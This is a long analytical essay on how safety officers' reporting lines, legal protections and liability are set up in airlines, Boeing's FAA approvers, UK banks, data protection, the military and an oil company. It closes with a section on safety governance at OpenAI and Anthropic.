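BP was free to downgrade its central safety function once the court order requiring one had expired. A company has less freedom with a post that the law requires it to fill. Such laws name the post, specify who may hold it and give the holder a duty. They may also give the holder access to the company's top leadership, protect them from dismissal or make them personally liable. Most laws include only some of these provisions, so two people with similar titles can have very different powers.

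### Airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every large airline to have a director of safety. *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* (14 CFR 119.65, eCFR) lists five full-time posts, including the directors of operations and maintenance, and requires qualified people to hold them. An airline must tell the FAA within 10 days if it replaces one of these people or a post falls vacant.

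The airline decides what authority the director of safety has and writes it into its manual. The section does not set a reporting line or protect the director from dismissal. An airline that fired its director for an unwelcome warning would have to report the vacancy but not the reason. The FAA can also approve fewer posts, so the director at a small airline may have other duties.

A second set of rules, Part 5, instead requires each airline to name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff for them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this person keeps ultimate responsibility for safety whatever other jobs they hold. The executive must appoint managers to monitor safety controls and report back regularly, which gives safety staff a route to the executive, though not to the board.

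Part 5 puts the legal duty on line management rather than on an independent technical authority. This prevents an accountable executive from blaming someone else for withholding money, but it leaves one person to weigh safety against cost, as Robert Lund did at Thiokol in 1986. Each company decides which managers may accept a safety risk, and no engineer outside line management has to agree. Aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing have until 28 May 2027 to comply, according to the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*.

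### British banks

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, because regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible after the financial crisis. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before they start work. The bank gives the regulators a written statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map showing how these fit together, so that no important activity lacks an owner.

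The regime covers the chief executive and those who check the business, such as the heads of risk and compliance. A bank cannot remove its head of risk without the board's approval, and a named non-executive director must safeguard the independence of the risk function. That director therefore has a personal reason to ask why a head of risk is leaving.

### Data protection officers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 gives this officer the strongest protections of any post described here. The organisation must not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to "the highest management level", and the organisation must provide the resources they need.

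A data protection officer only advises and monitors. Managers can act against the advice, and the organisation, not the officer, is liable if that breaks the law. The officer's protection against dismissal is also limited, since an employer can still dismiss an officer for reasons unrelated to the role. German law is stricter and requires just cause for any dismissal, a rule the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2022.

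The GDPR also bars data protection officers from holding other jobs that conflict with the role. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk and audit, and so could check their own decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an officer cannot also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. A similar rule at NASA might have kept the associate administrator from also becoming chief engineer.

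### Military duty holders after the Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. He also found that a competent safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe to operate, could have exposed the danger. The Nimrod's safety case, finished a year before the accident, left many hazards unresolved.

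Before the accident, the leader of the team that supported the Nimrod already held a formal delegation for its airworthiness, but also had to keep the aircraft available and cut costs. Haddon-Cave thought years of cuts and reorganisation had diluted responsibility for airworthiness across the Ministry of Defence. He compared the accident with Columbia and Texas City, and criticised ten people by name.

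The ministry created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010. It also made certain commanders *duty holders*, who are personally responsible for the risk to life from the flying they control. There are three levels, from the commander closest to the flying up to the head of the service. Duty holders must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If they cannot, they must stop the flying or refer the risk to the duty holder above them.

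This design resembles the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme in that the commander who wants to fly does not write the airworthiness rules. It also gives the person who will answer for an accident the power to prevent it, but that power is limited. A duty holder who needs a new fuel system must get the money from someone else, and until it arrives the only other choice may be to ground aircraft that troops depend on.

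### Posts with power and posts with blame

| Post | What the holder controls | Route to the top | Protection from dismissal | Personal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline director of safety | Whatever the airline's manual provides | Not set by section 119.65 | None in section 119.65 | Must carry out the duties lawfully |
| Accountable executive | Operations, money and staff | Already at or near the top | None in Part 5 | Ultimate responsibility for safety |
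| Bank's head of risk | Risk controls, but not the business | Access to the board | Board must approve removal | Fines and bans |
| Data protection officer | Nothing, but gives advice | Highest management level | Cannot be dismissed for doing the job | None for the organisation's breaches |
| Military duty holder | Whether aircraft fly | Higher duty holders | Ordinary military rules | Responsible for risk to life |

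It is reasonable to hold the accountable executive and the duty holder responsible for what happens because they can change it. The data protection officer has little power but also little liability. The head of risk is in a more awkward position because other executives choose the bank's business and its budget for controls. A head of risk who can be fined for weak controls but cannot insist on better ones takes the blame for those executives' decisions, and access to the board helps only if directors act on what they hear.

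A director of safety could end up worse off than any of the other named individuals. An airline could give the director a broad duty in its manual without the authority to carry it out, and after an accident the director would be the obvious person to ask why nobody had acted.

### Boeing's approvers before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing employs more than 1,000 people who approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on behalf of the FAA. They work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which Boeing has been part of since 2009, and the FAA calls them unit members. A unit member can hold up an aircraft by refusing to sign, which is a stronger power than most of the safety staff at BP or Davis-Besse had. But Boeing pays their salaries and wants them to sign.

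Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the approvers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

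The committee also described how, in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an approver agreed. This kind of agreement is harder to guard against than bullying, because nobody has to threaten an approver who already sees the question as the company does.

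The FAA's enforcement cases from this period concerned a different aircraft, the 787. FAA (2020) alleged that managers had pressured approvers at Boeing's South Carolina plant between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during an inspection in February 2020. For almost two years, employees in two units had also reported to managers outside the structure the FAA had approved. The agency found that the approvers had nevertheless done their jobs properly.

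Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1,217,854 for these cases, under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The FAA dropped one allegation, that Boeing had retaliated against a manager in the approvers' unit for reporting undue pressure, after reassessing the strength of the evidence. The NRC had similar trouble with its retaliation case against TVA. An employer can usually offer another reason for a bad appraisal or a transfer, and the regulator then has to prove that the motive was retaliation.

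### The 2020 law against interference

In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful, under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, for supervisors at companies that build large airliners to interfere with employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can fine a supervisor personally and also take action against the company. A manufacturer can select new approvers, but the FAA has to approve them.

The law defines two kinds of interference. One is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the approver improperly. The other is giving approvers other duties that conflict with their approval work. The definition clearly covers a supervisor who shouts at an approver, but it probably does not cover one who quietly ranks the approver below colleagues at the next pay review, unless there is evidence of the reason.

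Approvers must report interference to an office that their company designates. That office investigates and sends the results to the FAA, so Boeing is the first to judge a complaint against itself. The FAA gets a record, but an approver who distrusts the company might not report interference.

### The 2019 reorganisation and the expert panel

In 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board adopted a committee's proposal that all the company's engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports directly to the chief executive. Boeing also created a product safety organisation whose leader reported both to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board. The process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery had no such access to the board. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit whose staff approve work on the regulator's behalf from its design engineers and business units,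 and placed it under a new chief aerospace safety officer.

The change meant the solid reporting line no longer ran to the managers responsible for selling and delivering aircraft. The approvers were still not completely separate from the engineers whose work they check, because the chief aerospace safety officer also reported to the chief engineer. A dispute between the two groups could reach one executive responsible for both.

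An expert panel began the outside review required by the 2020 law in March 2023 and spent a year on it, interviewing more than 250 people and reading over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed.

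Some approvers told the panel that their managers had treated them differently, or changed their assignments, after they raised concerns. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. In the company's annual audits of approval work, the supervisor who decided an approver's pay could be one of the people assessing them.

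The panel also found a drawback to the new protections. Some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with approvers, and some people treated a heated argument about it as interference. Approvers need those arguments to understand a design, so a company that tries to protect them by keeping its engineers quiet could leave them less informed.

The FAA itself sometimes undermined the approvers who represented it at Boeing. Its staff described cases in which an approver had resisted the company and FAA managers then made an agreement with Boeing that overruled both the approver and the FAA team overseeing Boeing's approvers, without consulting either.

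Interviews like these are good evidence that such pressure existed, but they don't show how common it was. When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to support the approvers were working, the company provided none. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

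### The 2025 penalty and the return of Boeing's powers

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, some of them connected with the blowout. According to FAA (2025), a Boeing employee outside the approvers' unit pressed an approver to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the approver had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

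The pressure came after both reorganisations and the new law, but before the panel had finished its work. The approver still reached an independent judgment, so the case is evidence against the protections more than against the approver. The FAA proposed penalties only against Boeing. The 2020 law's personal fines apply to supervisors, and the agency's announcement described the person who applied the pressure only as an employee.

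The FAA said it had used its maximum statutory authority, though the fine also covered hundreds of quality violations and two aircraft that Boeing had presented as airworthy when they were not. Tolomia reported in *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure* that Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the public did not find out until the FAA told Reuters in September. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) carried the Reuters story. A fine this small, paid without publicity, is unlikely to change how a company of Boeing's size treats its delivery schedule.

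Boeing's approvers have meanwhile regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, the final check on each new aircraft. The FAA had withdrawn that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Two weeks after proposing the fines, the agency let them issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks with its own inspectors (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 it let them issue certificates for all new aircraft of both types, explaining that production quality findings had been comparable over eight months, whoever issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

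The approvers and federal inspectors checked aircraft from the same factories in alternating weeks, which made for a better test than most companies' safety arrangements get. The results suggest that the approvers missed little that federal inspectors would have caught. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so managers had good reason not to pressure approvers during those months. The arrangement will face a harder test when deliveries are late and nobody is comparing results. The German trade site airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the transport department's inspector general is also examining how the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers.

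### Personal liability and defensive paperwork

British bank regulators have more experience than the FAA in holding individuals liable. They can punish a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original 2013 legislation would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

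Regulators have published few penalties. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley for misleading the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases were about his own conduct, much as the prosecutions after Davis-Besse were about what employees told the NRC.

The case of Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, is a closer parallel to a safety failure. The bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to oversee the supplier running the system. TSB itself was fined £48.65 million. Such cases are rare, perhaps because the regime deters carelessness or because regulators find it hard to prove.

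Critics argue that personal liability produces defensive paperwork. Managers who may have to show that they took reasonable steps have reason to collect minutes, attestations and signatures from subordinates. These records take time to produce, and a manager may ask for a signed assurance that a system works to avoid an awkward conversation about whether it does. Liability may also make people reluctant to write down doubts that an investigator could later quote. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's administrative burden.

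One reply is that paperwork protects a manager only if it deals with the problem. Abarca had assurances from the supplier, but the regulator found that he had not made sure they were good enough. The regime's written statements of responsibility also help because a bank has to settle who owns a risk before anything goes wrong. Nobody had to do that for foam strikes on the shuttle, and neither the office managing the tank nor the one managing the orbiter owned the risk.

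The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation reported that about 95 per cent of respondents thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak support because they were answering their own regulator. The Nimrod case is more persuasive. Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had become a box-ticking exercise because people assumed the aircraft was safe. This happened without a regime of personal fines, which suggests that liability is not the main cause of empty paperwork.

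Even so, liability can make the habit worse when the person liable has no other way to respond. A duty holder who doubts that an aircraft is safe can ground it, and an approver can refuse to sign, but an adviser who can do neither can only put their concerns in writing.

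## Studies that compare reporting lines

Accident investigators start with an organisation that failed and then examine its reporting lines. They may find that the safety staff answered to a production manager, but they cannot tell how many organisations with the same arrangement never had an accident. To learn whether the reporting line itself matters, researchers have to compare many organisations, including ones that had no accident.

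Reporting lines are easiest to compare in banks. Hundreds of banks publish annual reports on how they are run, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them all at once, and their losses are easy to measure. A bank's nearest equivalent to a safety chief is the chief risk officer, who oversees the risks in its lending, trading and other business.

### Risk officers who reported to the board

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether US banks performed better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors. It uses 2006 data on 372 banks, but only the larger ones disclosed enough about their reporting lines, which left 85 banks with median assets of about $10 billion. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other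 72 fell into neither group. Most banks at the time had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

Aebi and colleagues mainly measured the gain or loss from holding a bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. The 85 banks' shares lost 26 per cent on average. The study also looked at return on equity, meaning a bank's profits for 2007 and 2008 as a share of the book value of its shareholders' stake at the end of 2006. It used regression to estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant, including each bank's size, capital, deposits, loans, mix of income, earlier share performance, and the size and make-up of its board.

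| Risk officer reported to | Banks | Share return, compared with the other 72 | Return on equity, compared with the other 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 10 points higher |
| Chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |

On these estimates, $100 invested in an otherwise typical bank would have shrunk to about $98 if the risk officer reported to the board and about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. When Aebi and colleagues varied the control variables, the advantage of reporting to the board ranged from 24 to 33 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive ranged from 28 to 37. Both differences held up when they controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 financial crisis.

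A reporting line seems unlikely to have been worth half of a bank's market value. The estimates rest on 13 banks, so one bad result can change them a lot. If one of the six banks in the chief executive group had lost everything instead of the average 26 per cent, the group's average would have been 12 percentage points worse. The estimate for that group also only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

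The result for the chief executive group is also odd because a risk officer who reports to the chief executive is more senior than a head of risk who reports to the chief financial officer, yet these banks did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives cared about growth and gave risk too little attention. But a head of risk under the finance chief also works for the chief executive, one level further down. The six banks may have had something else in common, such as a complicated business that led them to appoint a senior risk officer.

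Other formal arrangements made little difference. About one in eight of the 372 banks had its risk officer on the executive board, and the shares of those banks did no better than the rest. A board risk committee did not help by itself either. Among the 85 banks, having one was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting it held in a year was associated with returns about five points higher. A committee would have had to meet seven times a year to be associated with higher returns than having no committee, and committees met four times a year on average.

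Afanasyeva, Lapina and Scherbina, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance and Investment Banking*, studied the same question in 29 large investment banks in 2011. Fourteen were in Eastern Europe and eight in the United States, so it would be hard to separate the effect of a reporting line from differences between national banking systems.

### An index of risk officers' standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength and independence of risk management at 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together these companies held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

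The score in their 2010 draft was based on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered whether the directors on the risk committee had worked in banking and how often the committee met. These factors measure the risk officer's standing and the board's attention to risk, but not who appraises or can remove the officer. Pay is a crude measure of standing, but it probably gives some indication of whether traders would take a refusal seriously.

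The main outcome was *tail risk*, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. This is closer to a safety engineer's concerns than an average return is. Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

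In the 2010 draft, which covered 74 companies from 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk. One standard deviation in the score is roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly strong one. If tail risk followed a bell curve, a fall that size would move a company from the middle to about the safest quarter. The draft measured tail risk a little differently, on the worst days for the stock market as a whole, so the figure is only a guide to the later results.

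The draft also suggests how strong risk management may have helped. During the crisis, the higher-scoring companies held fewer privately issued mortgage securities without government backing and traded less in derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who found that fewer borrowers defaulted on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' total pay. Defaults are a better test than share prices because risk managers influence which loans are approved.

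### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also hire a powerful risk officer. If so, its good record comes from its caution, and giving a reckless bank the same officer would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli considered both this possibility and the opposite one, that banks with dangerous businesses hire strong risk officers because they need them. In that case, a simple comparison would make the officers look less useful than they are.

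Risk management scores were higher at banks with less capital, bigger derivatives operations, and chief executives whose pay rose when the share price became more volatile. This fits the idea that risky banks invest in control. But the banks with the highest tail risk in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management for the next decade, and did not strengthen it any more than others did. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to last, even after a bad year.

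To control for lasting attitudes, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in other years. This prevents false results from companies that are always conservative or always well managed, but not from companies whose attitudes change. A new chief executive might sell off risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, for example, and the drop in risk would then look like the officer's doing. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this with further statistical methods and concluded that it could not explain the whole result, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

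Aebi and colleagues had fewer ways to deal with the problem. They used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis cannot have caused the differences in those lines. But they acknowledged that they could not correct for unmeasured differences between banks. Doing so would have required something that changed banks' reporting lines without affecting their performance in any other way.

A regulator could create a useful comparison by requiring some banks to change whom their risk officers report to and leaving similar banks alone, or by phasing in a rule at different dates. The effects of most changes in reporting lines are harder to isolate, because companies tend to reorganise safety after a disaster, when they are also spending more, replacing managers and being watched more closely.

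### Reporting to a board that wants growth

Several studies of the crisis suggest that many bank directors did not want to hear about risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a larger share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did significantly worse in some versions of the analysis. They describe similar findings by Erkens and colleagues, who studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Cornett and colleagues found the opposite at about 300 US banks, where more independent boards were associated with better results.

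One explanation for the poor results is that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer reporting to such a board could have raised concerns independently of management, but the directors would have disagreed. Safety staff who report to the directors of an industrial company could face the same problem, since those directors also answer to shareholders.

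Erkens and colleagues had another explanation. Companies with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which made them less likely to fail but moved value from existing shareholders to creditors. A prudent decision could therefore lower a bank's share returns, which casts doubt on those returns as a measure of safety.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher risk management scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. Aebi and colleagues warn that raising the risk officer's rank may somewhat reduce a bank's performance in normal times. If so, a chief executive who weakens the risk function during a boom may look successful for years, much as NASA's managers did in the MIT group's simulations.

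### Three incidents at an oil company

Most of the evidence on reporting lines in industry comes from case studies. Savitha Balu's Australian National University thesis on how *hierarchical structures limit the capacity of technical experts and specialists* examines Hopkins's argument that specialists need independent reporting lines.

Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020), in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, studied an oil and gas company without independent reporting lines for safety. Their fieldwork in its exploration and production business in 2016 and 2017 drew on meetings, interviews and documents. The safety manager at each operating unit reported to the unit's general manager and had only a dotted line to the corporate safety department. When the company reorganised its human resources staff at about the same time, it gave them a solid line to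 head office, making human resources more centralised than safety.

The corporate safety department had one expert doing technical work on process safety, with an impossible workload. Another group of process safety specialists worked in the production business. Operating staff who disliked the advice they got from one side sometimes went to the other for an answer they liked better, so the experts had to check with each other informally.

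The clearest of the three incidents concerned a waiver. A revised company standard required crews working on onshore wells to separate the gas and burn it in a flare, whatever the gas content. One operating unit had too few flares under its contract. Without consulting the engineers who wrote the standard, its staff did a simple hazard analysis and approved releasing the gas into the air, provided that someone monitored the concentration with portable detectors. They had approved three such waivers within two months. On the day of the accident nobody did the monitoring, and two hours into the job a cloud of gas caught fire and severely injured two operators.

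This is strong evidence that managers who need an exception should not approve it themselves, because an engineer who knew why the standard had changed would have had an obvious objection. It is weaker evidence about reporting lines, because the company might have prevented the fire by requiring the standard's owners to sign every waiver, without replacing its safety managers or changing whom they reported to.

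In another case, two production facilities each lost a backup pump from a safety system. Staff at one analysed the risk and paid for a temporary replacement. Staff at the other decided that nothing important had changed and ran the facility for almost two months without extra precautions, until the regulator shut it down. Monteiro and colleagues blame the decentralised structure for letting the two sites interpret the same rule differently. But both sites had that structure, so it cannot explain why one of them got the decision right.

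The remaining case points partly the other way. Two senior production executives asked the corporate safety department to look for bad practice during maintenance shutdowns. Its expert found that crews were following an inadequate procedure for removing and replacing bolts on pressurised pipe joints. The executives stopped the practice at once, despite the delay. A central department of the production business had written the procedure and left out relevant requirements from an industry standard. Centralising technical work spread the mistake to several sites, and a check by someone outside that department corrected it.

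Monteiro and colleagues chose the company because its safety function was highly decentralised, and did not study a centralised company for comparison. Hopkins was also testing his own theory. The incidents show in detail how local control can lead to bad decisions, but not how often it does, or how often a remote expert would have made a worse decision.

In the second part of their study, they propose embedding safety specialists in the operating units, much as BP said it would in 2010, but they did not test this design. They also discuss why companies resist the idea until after a major accident.

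### How far the results travel

Research on banks suggests that companies that give their risk staff more standing tend to suffer smaller extreme losses. The estimated effects are large, but they probably overstate what a company would gain by copying the arrangement, since part of the difference comes from the kind of bank that adopts it. The evidence on whom the risk officer should report to comes from 13 banks and is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

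None of this research measures outcomes in nuclear power, spaceflight, aircraft manufacturing or AI development. Applying the bank results to those fields assumes that risk officers and safety engineers face similar problems. Both have to refuse things that would make money, but a bank can check its risk estimates against prices every day, while an engineer may have to judge a hazard that has never caused an accident. With less data to present, the engineer gains less from better access to senior leaders.

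The bank studies would be difficult to repeat in those industries because major accidents are so rare. If one company in 100 had a major accident each year, and a better reporting line halved the risk, researchers would have to follow about 470 companies with each type of reporting line for ten years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer companies than that build airliners or run reactors. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as leaks, overdue repairs or waivers that an outside engineer later judged unsafe. But those counts depend on people reporting honestly, and a stronger safety function may well lead people to report more problems.

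## Who safety staff answer to at AI companies

The evidence about reporting lines at banks and oil companies comes from decades of accidents, losses and official inquiries. The evidence about AI companies consists mainly of policies they wrote themselves, some court testimony and press reports, and most of it is less than two years old.

Leading developers publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Most frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Someone has to test each new model, judge whether it has crossed a threshold, and make the *release decision*, which is whether to allow its use outside or inside the company.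 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide these jobs differently, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their arrangements in 2026.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. The group has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisory group (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). That change would make the advisory group's approval mandatory, but its members would still be company leaders.

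In a July 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the teams that supply the evidence under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

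In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

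Despite OpenAI's denial, its account and Constantin's agree that senior people handle each risk separately. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, though on OpenAI's account Jain would have one. Whether the risk leads form a team depends on details that OpenAI has not published, such as whether they have their own staff and who decides their pay.

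OpenAI described the change as streamlining, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). It gave a fuller reason for an earlier reorganisation of its research, safety and policy teams in *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), saying it wanted to strengthen collaboration and connect the teams more closely. This is the usual argument for keeping specialists close to the work, and it has some merit here.

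BP made the same case for placing safety specialists in its business units, but it promised them a separate chain of command that joined the business's only at the chief executive. OpenAI's safety and research reporting lines now meet at a vice-president. Research leaders are an AI company's closest equivalent to production managers, since they are responsible for building more capable models and for how soon those models are ready. A safety lead who wants to hold back a model may therefore have to persuade someone who is also responsible for finishing it.

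### The OpenAI Foundation's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the company's managers and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee until 2024, when the company made it independent and confirmed that the committee could delay a release. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

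When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about this committee. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security, according to a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring.

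In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data before a final review had also held up a model at other times, and that the company had not resisted.

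Kolter's court testimony is unusually direct evidence of an outside body slowing an AI release. The committee's requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. If a model cannot be released until the committee is satisfied, the company has to make its case first. The Challenger engineers had no such rule behind them. But nobody has said which models Kolter meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The length matters because a company may accept a delay of a few days without complaint but fight one of three months.

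Almost everyone on the foundation's board also sits on the company's board. In November 2025 that was true of all the committee's members except Kolter, who has the right to observe company board meetings. By September 2026 OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a business that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. When company directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. They have to do the reverse of what Robert Lund did at Thiokol and take off a management hat whenever a safety question comes up. The legal duty makes that easier to insist on, but directors who have worked on revenue plans will still remember them when they decide on safety.

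The restructuring agreements required a second foundation director with no seat on the company's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain noted in September that OpenAI had not named one. Paul Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement. He joined the foundation's board and the committee, and will be a nonvoting observer on the company's board (OpenAI Foundation). Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

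Christiano can question the technical claims put to the committee in detail, but he may not have time to examine them all. The members work part-time, and OpenAI's leaders brief them on the safety tests of major models. Campaigners found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the committee check what it is told, and the agreement requiring the company to provide the foundation with resources is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". NASA's chief engineer had a staff of 20 in 1986, which was too few. If the committee has no such staff, its members can assess the evidence managers bring them but will struggle to identify what is missing.

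### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the models. They send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board.

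The officer's other duties include interpreting the policy, reviewing major contracts, and ensuring that safety work has enough resources. The role is a broad version of what NASA calls technical authority. The officer appears to have a power of consent, since the policy requires approval from both the officer and the chief executive. But the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them, and it does not specify whom the officer reports to or who can remove the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder may find it easier than a junior executive to refuse the chief executive, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the research.

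The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve a Risk Report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors imposing similar risks anyway. The people who write the report will usually be the first to judge how heavily it relies on that argument, and if they decide that it plays only a minor part, the trustees' approval isn't needed. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar advantage when he interpreted the booster's temperature limit before the Challenger launch.

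Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. The July policy does not include this. They also pointed out that earlier versions of the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause, which weakened the incentive to understate a danger but also removed a commitment that staff could have held their managers to.

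Since 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly (Anthropic (2026)). It can also elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees cannot stop a release themselves, but they no longer have to rely entirely on management for information. They can replace directors who ignore what the trustees learn, though this could take months when a release may be days away.

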